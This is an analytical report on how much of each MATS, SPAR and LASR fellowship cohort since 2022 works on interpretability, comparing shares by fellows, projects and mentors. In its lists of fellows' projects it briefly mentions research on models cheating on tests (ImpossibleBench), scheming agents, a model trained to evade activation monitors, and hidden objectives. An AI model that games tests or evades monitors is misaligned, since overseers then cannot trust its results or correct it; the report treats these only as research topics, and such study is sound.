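# How Much of Each AI Safety Fellowship Cohort Works on Interpretability: Counts from MATS, SPAR, LASR and Similar Programs Since 2022

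## The fellowship programs and the records they publish

AI safety fellowships are short research programs for people entering AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. A program places each participant, or fellow, with a researcher at an AI company, a university or a non-profit, who mentors them on a project for a few months. The fellows in one run of a program make up a cohort.

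Many fellows work on interpretability, the study of how a trained AI model produces its behaviour. Any count of them must rely on what the programs publish about each cohort. The cohorts are large compared with the field they train people for. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in their report on the MATS program's winter 2023–24 cohort, compare its roughly 60 places with a total of about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

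### MATS, SPAR and LASR

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started MATS in late 2021 as a trial with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. MATS is now an independent non-profit. Its name first stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" and now, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, stands for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security". The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley and London, and MATS allows remote participation case by case. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2025 and moved to three in 2026. Older documents call participants "scholars", the term MATS used until recently.

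SPAR, originally the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It belongs to Kairos, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety. For its spring 2025 round, SPAR (2025) announced an online demo day with more than 40 technical and governance projects, each done over three months. SPAR fellows fit their research around a job or a degree, so each does fewer hours of research than a MATS fellow.

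Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, runs LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), a full-time, in-person program of about three months. Fellows work in small teams, each with a supervisor, and each team writes a paper. A count of LASR projects will therefore be well below a count of fellows.

### How a fellow comes to a topic

*MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd) describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisors and uses their ratings to choose mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick the specific project. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take about 80. Twelve advisors rated the applicants out of ten. MATS accepted those with an average rating of 7 or more, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

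MATS also decides how many fellows each mentor may take. Rocket and colleagues write that in winter 2023–24 it allocated places based on the value of giving each mentor one more fellow, up to a limit the mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newcomer got one.

MATS determines much of a cohort's subject matter before applications open. When more people apply to interpretability mentors, the main effect is that those mentors reject more applicants. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% for one mentor to 33% for another.

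MATS selects fellows through streams and tracks. A stream consists of one or more mentors, their research agenda and the fellows they take. A track is a broad research area that groups several streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally. That round had about 2,200 applicants for some 120 offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data (MATS, 2026). Applicants now apply to tracks first, and those who pass the first evaluations apply to streams. MATS then makes the final match using the mentors' ranking of applicants and the applicants' ranking of streams.

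The mentor's influence on the project varies widely. In a survey for the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, about a quarter of fellows reported total control over their research direction. Another quarter had received a project or picked one from a list, and the other half were in between. Some fellows worked with people from other streams, and a few changed streams.

MATS's stream descriptions for summer 2026 show the same spread. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction. In a stream on the theory of trustworthy AI, mentor and fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week. The "megastream", a coalition of mentors from Anthropic and other organisations, opens with a session at which dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, state their preferences and receive a project in week two. The megastream covers subjects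 from AI control and security to the internals of models, so readers in the spring could not have known from its description how many of its fellows would work on interpretability.

### Interpretability and the areas beside it

Interpretability in the broad sense is research that tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its behaviour, by any method. For example, when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a researcher can change one sentence of that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, includes this kind of work in his interpretability stream. In summer 2025 two of his fellows, Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan, looked for "thought anchors", the sentences that a piece of reasoning depends on most. Their abstract, in the list of projects from MATS (2025), mentions both methods that look inside the model and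 methods that do not.

Mechanistic interpretability is narrower. It analyses a network's internal weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) to find the computation it performs. Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and their co-authors studied a network that had learned to solve mazes. They found eleven channels (separate sheets of activations) that track the goal's location, and could partly control where the network went by altering those channels by hand. MATS lists the study among the publications on its *Winter 2023* page. A count of mechanistic interpretability includes the maze study but excludes work on written reasoning that doesn't examine the model's internals.

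Calculating interpretability's share of a cohort also requires the cohort's total size. Most of the work outside interpretability falls into five areas. The examples come from the summer 2025 projects.

- Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. Srikar Appalaraju worked on ImpossibleBench, a test of how often models cheat to get a good score.
- Oversight and control covers ways to supervise models and to limit the damage if one works against its users. Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper built monitors that watch an AI agent from the outside for signs of scheming.
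- Governance deals with laws, institutions and strategy. Pranav Mehta drew lessons for AI from the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis.
- Security protects AI systems from theft and attack, and also studies the attacks AI makes possible. Yoav Tzfati worked on standards that would let a company defend its models against a hostile state.
- Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical theory of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. Su Lee proposed a theory of agency meant to hold at every scale.

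MATS has changed its labels for these areas over time. In winter 2024–25 it had five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance and strategy, and "agency", which covered agent foundations and how AI systems cooperate and learn values. Filan and Kidd warn that the tracks are coarse and may not fit each mentor's research. By summer 2025 the project list had a separate label for security. The seven tracks of MATS's *Autumn 2026* program are Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Interpretability is no longer a track, so readers have to classify that cohort's streams one by one.

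### What the programs publish, and when

The earliest record of a cohort is the list of mentors published with the call for applications, which gives names and sometimes research interests. This list can change. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* named Daniel Kokotajlo, but the retrospective on that cohort lists Claudia Shi and not Kokotajlo. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* described the selection of mentors as final, but three of the people it named (Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris) are missing from the list that Rocket and colleagues published afterwards. A mentor can also stay on the list but have no fellows, as happened in summer 2023 when one mentor found no applicant who met the required standard.

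Stream lists come from the same stage of a cohort but contain more detail. For each stream, MATS describes the agenda, the kind of fellow the mentor wants and how the group will choose projects. These descriptions are plans, and they seldom include the number of fellows a stream will take.

A project catalogue appears at the end of a cohort. The summer 2025 MATS cohort presented its work at a symposium on August 22, and *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) announced the catalogue on September 9. Each entry has a title, the fellows' names, the mentor, a track and an abstract of a few lines. A catalogue is the closest record of what fellows did, though much of the work was unfinished and some abstracts describe only what the fellows planned to do next.

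Program staff write retrospectives some months after a cohort, based largely on surveys of fellows and mentors. These reports can contain figures that no outsider could work out, such as a breakdown of the symposium talks by subject. Programs usually don't publish the detail behind such figures. The breakdown in the summer 2023 retrospective, for instance, leaves out some fellows' work and lists some projects under more than one heading.

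Publication lists take the longest to fill. Several MATS cohort pages have one, with abstracts and citation counts, and papers from the extension phase or later can be added years after the cohort. The lists are also very incomplete. The summer 2022 page has two publications for 31 fellows, and the winter 2022–23 page has eight for 58. The "Date" field beside each paper is not a reliable publication date, since several papers from the winter 2022–23 cohort are dated August 17, 2026. MATS also publishes profiles of selected alumni that name their cohort and mentor, which are useful for looking up individual fellows but not for counting a whole cohort.

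Because these records list different things (mentors, projects, talks, papers), the same cohort can yield several different interpretability shares.

### The MATS cohorts from 2022 to 2026

The table lists the size of each MATS cohort since the first full-scale one, along with the records a reader could use to classify its research. The number after each cohort's name follows MATS's own numbering, which counts the 2021–22 trial as the first. A dash means MATS's page for the cohort gives no figure.

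| Cohort | Main program | Fellows | Mentors | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 (2) | From June 2022: 5 weeks online, 8 in Berkeley | 31 | 7 | Mentor list, short publication list |
| Winter 2022–23 (3) | 6 weeks online, 2 months in Berkeley | 58 | 17 | Mentor list, publication list |
| Summer 2023 (4) | July 10 – Sept 1, 2023 | 60 | 15 | Mentor list, retrospective |
| Winter 2023–24 (5) | Early 2024, with some training from Nov 20, 2023 | 63 | 20 or 23 | Mentor list, retrospective, publication list |
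| Summer 2024 (6) | 10 weeks in Berkeley | about 90 | 40 | Publication list |
| Winter 2024–25 (7) | Jan 6 – Mar 14, 2025 | about 80 (planned) | about 55 | Mentor list, report on mentor selection |
| Summer 2025 (8) | June 16 – Aug 22, 2025 | 98 | 57 | Project catalogue |
| Winter 2026 (9) | Early 2026 | – | – | Program page without a stream list |
| Summer 2026 (10) | June – August 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | Stream list |
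| Autumn 2026 (11) | Sept 28 – Dec 4, 2026 | – | – | Stream list |

Most of the cohort sizes come from MATS's own pages, including those for summer 2024 and summer 2025. For winter 2023–24, MATS counts 20 mentors. Rocket and colleagues also give 20 in their summary, but later name 23 people.

The winter 2024–25 figures are less certain. MATS expected 80 fellows when it chose the mentors, and the count of 55 mentors comes from a reader who tallied them from its website and left the number in a comment under Filan and Kidd's report. The 80 is consistent with a March 2025 notice in which MATS (2025) put each of its last two cohorts at roughly 80 to 90. The largest gap is winter 2026, for which MATS's cohort page gives neither numbers nor streams.

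"Fellows" here means people who reached the research phase. In summer 2023, 69 people entered the training phase and 60 went on to research. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda alone took 30 people into training and kept 10. Counting trainees as fellows would give a larger cohort and, since Nanda's stream is in interpretability, a different mix of subjects.

An alumni survey offers a rough check on the early rows. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The three cohorts from summer 2022 to summer 2023 add up to 149. The other eight or so could plausibly have come from the single-mentor trial of 2021–22, if few people attended twice.

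## Choosing what to count: four shares for one cohort

The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort had 63 fellows, and there are four published figures for how much of it worked on interpretability. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 52% of presentations at the closing symposium featured interpretability and that 37% of talks were on mechanistic interpretability. Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the retrospective, commented under it that 44% of "scholar research" was on interpretability. Another commenter, a mentor in the next cohort, counted about 8 interpretability mentors out of 23, or 35%.

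All four shares could be correct, because they count different things. None comes with a full account of its method, so some entries in the table below are inferred and marked "probably".

| Share | Given by | Unit | Definition | Work that fits two areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Rocket and colleagues | Talks | Broad | Probably counts if interpretability is one of the areas |
| 44% | Kidd | Probably fellows | Probably broad | Probably goes to one area only |
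| 37% | Rocket and colleagues | Talks | Narrow | Unknown |
| 35% | A commenter | Mentors | Narrow, loosely applied | Probably one area per mentor |

### Broad and narrow definitions

The gap between 52% and 37% is the easiest to explain, since both figures describe talks at the same symposium. Rocket and colleagues sort the mentors' work into ten research agendas, three of which have interpretability in their name: mechanistic, developmental and concept-based. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Concept-based interpretability looks for high-level concepts in a model, such as its goals. A talk on either of these two would count towards the 52% but not the 37%.

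If that is the whole explanation, about three in ten interpretability talks (15 of every 52) were not mechanistic. Rocket and colleagues don't say so, but they present the talks both by agenda and in coarser categories, which would produce one narrow figure and one broad one. The two are easy to confuse. In their summary, they announce a move away from interpretability in general, but in the body they describe that change as having fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors.

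"Mechanistic" also has a stricter and a looser sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Hardly any ten-week project would meet that standard. The looser sense, from Neel Nanda's description of his stream in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, is easier to apply. It requires a rigorous understanding of a model's internals, but the question can be very narrow.

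The harder cases lie at the outer edge of the broad definition. MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability* describes the plans of three mentors from this cohort:

- Jessica Rumbelow proposed methods that treat the model as a black box, such as generating the inputs that a model takes to be the purest example of some output. This is interpretability in the broad sense only.
- Erik Jenner's interests included mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses a model's internals to notice when it is behaving abnormally. Jenner expected benefits like those of interpretability without anyone having to understand the model. The method therefore explains nothing, and a strict reader would exclude it under both definitions.
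- Stephen Casper wanted to edit what models know and to limit them to their intended uses. Some of that work requires finding where a model keeps its goals or knowledge, and some of it doesn't.

Counting by MATS's stream names includes every project these three mentors supervised. Applying the definition instead requires checking each project individually, and will probably give a lower count.

### Projects, fellows and mentors

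The figures also differ in their unit. There are three shares to choose from:

- Project share = interpretability projects ÷ all projects
- Fellow share = fellows working on interpretability ÷ all fellows
- Mentor share = mentors whose stream is in interpretability ÷ all mentors

The symposium figures are project shares, with talks standing in for projects. Each talk lasted ten minutes and presented a fellow's research project.

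The three shares are equal only if interpretability mentors have as many fellows as other mentors do, and interpretability projects have teams of the usual size. Simple arithmetic connects them:

- Fellow share = mentor share × (fellows per interpretability mentor ÷ fellows per mentor overall)
- Project share = fellow share × (fellows per project overall ÷ fellows per interpretability project)

A stream's share of mentors can differ widely from its share of fellows. Neel Nanda was one of 23 mentors (4%), but his stream had 10 of the 63 fellows (16%). Its fellow share was about 3.7 times its mentor share because the average mentor had only 2.7 fellows.

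The project share of this stream is in between. Nanda chose his fellows mainly on the results of a two-week research sprint that applicants did in pairs, and Rocket and colleagues write that the accepted pairs continued with the same projects. Ten fellows in pairs would have had five projects. If every other fellow in the cohort worked alone, the cohort had 58 projects and Nanda's stream had 9% of them. If other fellows also shared projects, the percentage is higher.

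In the comments on the retrospective, Nanda called the number of fellows a much more important measure of MATS's resources than the number of mentors, because the number of fellows per mentor varies so much. He had ten himself. He added that fellows are harder to count from outside. His stream stayed large in later cohorts. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* mentions eight fellows in summer 2025, when the average was below two per mentor.

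One large stream can shift the result for a whole cohort. Suppose that Nanda is among the commenter's eight mentors, and that the other seven each had 2.4 fellows, the average for all mentors except Nanda. The eight would then have had about 27 fellows, or 43% of the cohort's fellows, while making up 35% of its mentors.

The 43% is close to Kidd's 44% but doesn't confirm it, because the commenter meant to count only mechanistic interpretability, while Kidd wrote about interpretability in general. If both figures were exact, the developmental and concept-based streams would have had almost no fellows. More likely, the eight mentors include some from those streams, or some of the eight had fewer fellows than average.

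The commenter's count of eight winter mentors plausibly covers only mechanistic interpretability, given the method used for the next cohort. For that cohort, the commenter started from MATS's list of interpretability mentors, removed three whose projects sounded closer to a general science of deep learning (Casper, Nandi Schoots and the commenter), and counted the rest as mechanistic. The comment doesn't name the eight winter mentors, but the same test would have excluded Casper, who also mentored that winter. Including him in a broad count brings the share to at least 9 of 23 mentors, or 39%.

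### What the 44% measures

Kidd gave the 44% figure in two comments. In one, he applied it to "scholar research", which could mean people or projects. In the other, he explained where fellows hoped to work after the program, using percentages of fellows. Nanda, replying in the same discussion, also read the 44% as a share of fellows. So the figure is best read as a share of fellows, and it is the only such share published for this cohort.

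Kidd's other figures were 18% for evaluations and demonstrations, 17% for oversight and control, 8% for agent foundations and 3% for formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended). With interpretability, they total 90%. The rest presumably covers areas he didn't name, such as cooperative AI, another of the cohort's ten agendas. A total below 100% suggests single-label coding, which counts each fellow in only one area. Multi-label coding counts fellows in every area their work touches, so the total would usually exceed 100%.

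One of the five percentages doesn't fit a cohort of 63. Out of 63 fellows, 28 are 44%, 11 are 17%, 5 are 8% and 2 are 3%, but no whole number of fellows gives 18%, because 12 rounds to 19%. The smallest cohort that fits all five percentages is 66. Kidd may have worked from a slightly longer list, or split some fellows between areas. Either way the error is small, and 28 interpretability fellows is a reasonable estimate, give or take one or two.

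The estimate of 28 helps with the remaining gap, between 44% of fellows and 52% of talks. Nobody in the discussion explains this gap, and the text of the retrospective doesn't give the number of talks. The percentages don't determine that number either, because 24 and 17 talks out of 46 round to 52% and 37%, and so do 33 and 23 out of 63.

Several modest assumptions would each close the gap:

- Every fellow gave a talk, and five whose main area was something else also used interpretability. That makes 33 of 63 talks, or 52%.
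- Nine fellows outside interpretability gave no talk. That makes 28 of 54, again 52%.
- Teams outside interpretability were larger. If Nanda's ten fellows gave five talks and the other 18 interpretability fellows gave one each, there were 23 interpretability talks. The remaining 35 fellows would have to have given 21 talks between them, which also makes 52%.

The symposium's schedule is some evidence against the double-counting explanation. The symposium lasted two days, and the organisers gave the whole first day to interpretability. If the two days had similar numbers of talks, interpretability was the main subject of about half of all talks, rather than a secondary one. But the retrospective's use of the word "featured" supports double counting, and the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the question.

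### One label or several

The cohort's publications show how much the labelling rule matters. MATS's page for the cohort, which it now calls *Winter 2024*, lists 19 papers. Eight count as interpretability under any reasonable rule. One of them partly reverse-engineers how the language model Mamba tracks names in a sentence. Another introduces InterpBench, a set of small networks with known inner workings for testing interpretability methods.

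Two more papers belong to both interpretability and another area. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability", Jason Gross, the MATS fellow Thomas Kwa and their co-authors use interpretability for formal verification, reverse-engineering small networks to prove guarantees about their accuracy. "Gradient Routing", by four fellows and their mentor Alex Turner, introduces a way to train a network so that chosen capabilities end up in chosen parts of it. The paper presents uses in interpretability, oversight and the removal of dangerous knowledge.

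Single-label coding classifies each paper by its main goal, so neither of the two counts as interpretability and the share is 8 of 19, or 42%. Under multi-label coding both count, and the share is 10 of 19, or 53%. Both shares use the same papers and definition. A looser rule that admitted any work on a model's internals would also add papers such as one by Casper and others on making models safer by disturbing their activations during training. Their method changes the model without explaining it, so the paper doesn't meet either definition of interpretability.

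These percentages illustrate the effect of labelling but are not a good estimate for the cohort. Many projects never became papers, and some of the listed papers may come from elsewhere. For example, Victoria Krakovna co-authored two papers on the list but isn't among the cohort's 23 mentors.

Labelling people is harder than labelling papers. Thomas Kwa is an author of three papers on the list: InterpBench, the paper on compact proofs, and "Catastrophic Goodhart", which analyses what goes wrong when the reward used to train a model contains large errors. Kwa could count as an interpretability fellow, as a fraction of one, or (if "Catastrophic Goodhart" was his main project) not at all.

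"Catastrophic Goodhart" also shows the risk of classifying fellows by their mentor. Its co-authors are Kwa, another fellow named Drake Thomas, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whose stream was in interpretability. A count by stream would record both fellows' work on this paper as interpretability, though the paper has nothing to do with that field. The stream's description wouldn't reveal the error, because the five things MATS later listed as the work of Garriga-Alonso's 2024 fellows are all in interpretability and don't include this paper.

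Single-label coding by a project's main goal is the better default for comparing cohorts. The shares add up to 100%, and an area's share isn't inflated when projects in other areas borrow its methods. The weakness is that someone has to decide each project's main goal. Where those decisions would noticeably change the result, the multi-label share should appear next to the single-label one as an upper figure.

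### The total to divide by

The share also depends on which mentor total is used. Two are on record for this cohort, so eight mentors are 40% of the total if it is 20 and 35% if it is 23.

MATS gives 20 mentors, 16 of them new, but its retrospective names 16 new mentors and 7 returning ones, which makes 23. The difference probably comes from New York University's Alignment Research Group, which ran a joint stream. Four of its members (Shi Feng, Julian Michael, David Rein and Asa Cooper Stickland) are among the 23, and counting them as one mentor gives 20. MATS hasn't confirmed this. The higher number is the better denominator because readers can check it against a list of names.

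*Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, which predates the final list of 23 mentors, names 17 in one version and 22 in a longer one. Four of the final 23 (David Lindner, Jessica Rumbelow, Jérémy Scheurer and Andy Zou) are in neither version. Rumbelow worked on interpretability, so a share calculated from either version would have the wrong numerator and denominator.

The number of fellows is more certain, but the retrospective doesn't always use 63 as the total. Rocket and colleagues write that 42 fellows, or 76% of the cohort, applied to one funder, which implies a cohort of about 55. They probably divided by the number of survey respondents, since 56 fellows completed the final survey. Dividing the 28 interpretability fellows by 55 instead of 63 would raise their share from 44% to 51%, a larger change than most disputes over definitions would cause.

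### Which share to use

The fellow share is the best measure of where fellows' time goes. MATS fellows work full-time for roughly the same number of weeks, so a fifth of the fellows work about a fifth of the research hours. The share is also a fair guide to spending, because stipends in winter 2023–24 were $30 an hour whatever the subject. It is also the natural measure of how many people a program has trained in interpretability.

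The project share describes a cohort's research output. Projects are the right unit for estimating how many new interpretability results to expect from a cohort, because a team of four usually produces one paper, as does a fellow working alone. The project share may also be the only one available for programs that organise fellows into teams and publish only a list of projects.

The mentor share describes what a program offers applicants. It is available months before the other shares, and people deciding whether to apply can use it to see how many interpretability researchers are taking fellows. It is a poor guide to how many places there are. In winter 2023–24, most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for, while two got more than their stated maximum.

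Comparisons between cohorts should therefore use the fellow share, under the broad definition, wherever the records allow it. Kidd used the 44% this way when he compared it with MATS's target of 35% for the next cohort. Where the records cover only projects or mentors, the project or mentor share has to be used instead, with a warning if it appears in the same series as fellow shares. Each figure also needs its unit and definition, as in "44% of fellows, interpretability in the broad sense" rather than "44% interpretability".

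## Using the percentages that programs report

MATS has published a fraction of projects for summer 2023, an intended share of fellows for summer 2024 and a breakdown of accepted fellows for winter 2024–25. Because these figures measure different things, each needs adjusting before a reader can compare it with the others.

### Summer 2023: a fifth of final projects

MATS reported in its retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, that a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. A third involved evaluations or demonstrations, which are experiments that show a dangerous behaviour in a real model. The fractions probably describe talks at the closing symposium, since MATS sorted those talks into categories.

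The previous cohort's figure of one fifth uses a narrow definition of interpretability. For winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues report the share of talks under both a narrow definition (37%) and a broad one (52%). Only the 37% is comparable with the earlier figure, and it gives a rise of 17 percentage points between the two cohorts. Using the 52% would give a rise of 32 points, almost half of it from the change of definition.

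MATS did not report a broad share for summer 2023. If the ratio of broad to narrow shares was the same as in the next cohort, the broad share would be about 28%. This is a rough guess, because the two cohorts had different mentors.

Some fellows' work didn't appear at the symposium, and MATS doesn't identify those fellows. Ten of the 60 fellows took part remotely. If those ten gave no talks and the other 50 gave one each, the fifth of talks that covered mechanistic interpretability would be ten talks. The share of all 60 fellows working on it would then be 17% if no remote fellows did, and 33% if all ten did.

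The mentor list gives some support for a figure near a fifth. Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, the two mentors most clearly in mechanistic interpretability, made up 13% of the mentors. They would have accounted for 12 of the 60 fellows if they averaged six each, compared with four for mentors overall. That is plausible, since Nanda had ten fellows the following winter.

One reader of the retrospective thought both shares were too high and suggested half those numbers or less. The reader worried that MATS was favouring projects with quick, clear feedback over speculative and neglected ones. Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly supports research on AI systems like today's, and that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value. He added that the cohort had supported neglected areas such as agent foundations and cooperative AI.

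The reader also asked whether more than half of a program should go to these two areas, "assuming no overlap". MATS put some projects in several categories, so the two areas together could have covered as much as 53% of the projects (a fifth plus a third) if none overlapped, or as little as a third if every project in the smaller area was also in the larger one.

### Summer 2024: a target

For the summer 2024 cohort, Kidd published a MATS target of 35% of fellows' research on interpretability, 27% on oversight and control, and 17% on evaluations and demonstrations. He said the target reflected the available mentors and MATS's priorities. The plan moved about a tenth of the program from interpretability, which had 44% in the previous cohort, to oversight and control.

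The share fell, but the cohort grew from 63 fellows to about 90, so the number working on interpretability would have risen slightly, from about 28 the winter before to about 32 (35% of 90).

The commenter who counted the winter mentors found 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39 for summer 2024, or 28%. MATS's own list of interpretability mentors had 14 names, or 36%, because it included three people the commenter left out. The 36% matches Kidd's target better because both use a broad definition. But it doesn't independently confirm the target, since Kidd set the target with the same mentors in mind.

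Programs can miss their targets in several ways. In the next cohort, according to *MATS mentor selection*, some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. MATS then gave places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but still had 77 fellows instead of the 80 it wanted. Fellows can also choose projects outside their mentor's usual field.

MATS does not appear to have published a breakdown of what the summer 2024 fellows worked on. Its page for the cohort has only a "coming soon" notice where the list of streams should be. The best remaining evidence is the list of papers on the same page.

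### Counting the summer 2024 papers

MATS lists 35 papers for the cohort and names the fellows who worked on each. Seventeen of the 35 (49%) are on interpretability, judging by the main goal in each abstract. Eleven of the 17 are about building, testing or using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into simpler parts that people can interpret. Another is about a single direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests.

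Two of the 17 are debatable because they use interpretability tools to change a model rather than explain it. One tests whether sparse autoencoders can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and the other uses them to steer a model's output more precisely. Without these two, the count is 15 of 35, or 43%.

The page names 50 different fellows, of whom 25 (50%) worked on at least one interpretability paper, or 21 (42%) if the two debatable papers are excluded. These figures are well above the target of 35%, but biases in publication lists could explain the difference.

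The most serious bias comes from unpublished work. About 40 of the 90 fellows are missing from the list. MATS writes that the cohort had at least four governance mentors, yet none of the 35 papers is on governance. The list also has little theoretical work. MATS's profile *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* describes a fellow who spent the program on the mathematics of "natural latents", a theory of which concepts different minds would share. Another MATS profile, *Matthew Farr*, describes a fellow whose theoretical project had mentors from outside the AI companies. The list includes neither fellow's work.

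Even successful fellows often have no publication to list. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows in the extension to its winter 2023–24 program and found that 75% had published results in some form, including blog posts and code, about five months after the extension. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 17 of the 23 respondents (74%) whose latest cohort was summer 2024 or its extension reported a publication. More successful alumni tend to be more likely to answer such surveys, so the rate for the whole cohort was probably lower.

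Papers that come out long after a program ends are a second problem. A study of how AI models might act as insider threats is on the summer 2024 list, though its abstract cites a work from 2025. A list checked too early will leave out fellows in fields where papers take longer. Late papers can also end up under the wrong cohort. According to MATS's page *Can Rager*, work on SAE Bench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, began during the summer 2024 program, but MATS lists the resulting paper under winter 2024–25.

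Finally, some fellows have several papers, so the interpretability share of papers can differ from the share of fellows. Michael Pearce worked on three of the 17 interpretability papers. In this cohort the two shares are almost the same (49% of papers and 50% of named fellows), because fellows in other areas also worked on more than one paper.

Mentors in this cohort had 2.25 fellows on average, so four governance mentors would have had about nine of the missing fellows. Adding those nine to the 50 named fellows as a rough correction gives an interpretability share of 25 of 59 (42%), or 21 of 59 (36%) by the stricter count. Both figures still assume that the other 31 or so missing fellows had the same mix of subjects as the fellows with papers.

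The list also gives a minimum share without that assumption. If none of the missing fellows worked on interpretability, the 25 named ones would still be 28% of a cohort of 90 (23% on the stricter count). The 35% target is therefore plausible, though the actual share may have been several points higher.

### Winter 2024–25: fellows by their mentor's track

There appears to be no retrospective or project catalogue for the winter 2024–25 cohort, but Filan and Kidd's report on how MATS chose the mentors includes a breakdown of the cohort's mentors and fellows. The report's totals of 77 fellows and 38 mentors are firmer than the plans and website counts from before the program.

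| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 77 |

Cohorts are best compared by the share of fellows, which is 23% here. This is higher than the 18% share of mentors because interpretability mentors had 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.3 for governance mentors and an average of 2.0 for all mentors.

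The 23% is about half of the 44% that Kidd gave for winter 2023–24. Both figures seem to count each fellow once, in one area, so the comparison is fairly sound. MATS writes that it deliberately reduced interpretability's share in this cohort and increased the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control. It accepted 29% of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, compared with roughly 60% of applicants in each of the other two areas.

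Filan and Kidd sorted fellows by their mentor's track, not by project, so the 23% can include fellows whose work was in another area. Some co-mentors had not yet divided their fellows among themselves when the breakdown was made, but this doesn't affect the track totals because mentors who shared fellows were in the same track.

The breakdown is stronger evidence than a target, since it describes fellows MATS had accepted, but weaker evidence than a list of finished projects.

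### Testing the paper count against a known share

The Winter 2024–25 cohort is a useful test of publication lists because MATS also reports the share of fellows in each track. Of the 49 papers MATS lists for the cohort, 12 (24%) are clearly on interpretability, which nearly matches the 23% of fellows in the interpretability track.

Some of that agreement is luck, because one fellow, David Chanin, worked on four of the 12 papers, all about sparse autoencoders. Counting those four as one leaves 9 interpretability papers out of 46, or 20%. Repeats also occur outside interpretability, as with Daniel Tan's two papers on the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave much more widely.

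Counting fellows instead of papers removes the repeats. The page names 64 fellows, not counting Marius Hobbhahn, a mentor whom MATS lists as a fellow on one paper. Thirteen of them, again 20%, worked on an interpretability paper.

The labelling rule matters more in this cohort than in the previous one. Six other papers use interpretability methods or examine how a model reached its answer, but have another main goal. In one, researchers trained a model to evade monitors that read its activations, then analysed how it did so. In another, teams searched a model for a hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. Counting all six under multi-label coding raises the interpretability share from 24% to 37%.

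The list also shows that a fellow's work can differ from their mentor's track. Four fellows wrote a paper with Neel Nanda on getting Chinese language models to reveal facts that their developers had trained them to suppress. The methods that worked best were prompting and further training, so the paper isn't mainly about interpretability. MATS's breakdown would still count any of the four in Nanda's stream under interpretability.

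A close match in winter doesn't show that the summer 2024 list is equally reliable. The winter page names up to 64 of 77 fellows (83%), compared with about 56% for the summer page. Six of the winter names, including Can Rager, are also on the summer page, so some may belong elsewhere, but the winter page covers 75% of its cohort even without them. It also includes at least four governance papers, so it has no gap like the one in the summer list.

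The winter list gives a reason to think the summer interpretability share was somewhat above the 35% target, unless the missing governance and theory fellows account for the whole difference in listing rates. If the summer target was met, the summer list includes 25 of about 32 interpretability fellows (roughly 80%) but only 25 of the other 58 (43%). Interpretability fellows would then have been almost twice as likely as others to have a listed paper. The winter cohort shows no such advantage, with 13 names for 18 places in the interpretability track and 51 names for the other 59.

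### Why applicants' interests are a poor guide

In 2024 Kidd also published a chart of the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors. Both groups were most interested in interpretability. The chart covers a different set of people from the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, so it doesn't show either cohort's interests.

Kidd's chart covered people who had applied for either program, so it doesn't describe a single cohort. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 878 for winter 2024–25. The 1,331 are probably most of the summer applicants plus early winter ones, and the count may include unfinished applications.

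More than 90% of the summer applicants did not get a place, and a subject's popularity had little influence on who did. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account, describes the last stage of selection for that cohort. Mentors interviewed candidates and ranked them for MATS, which invited the highest-ranked candidates until it had filled its places.

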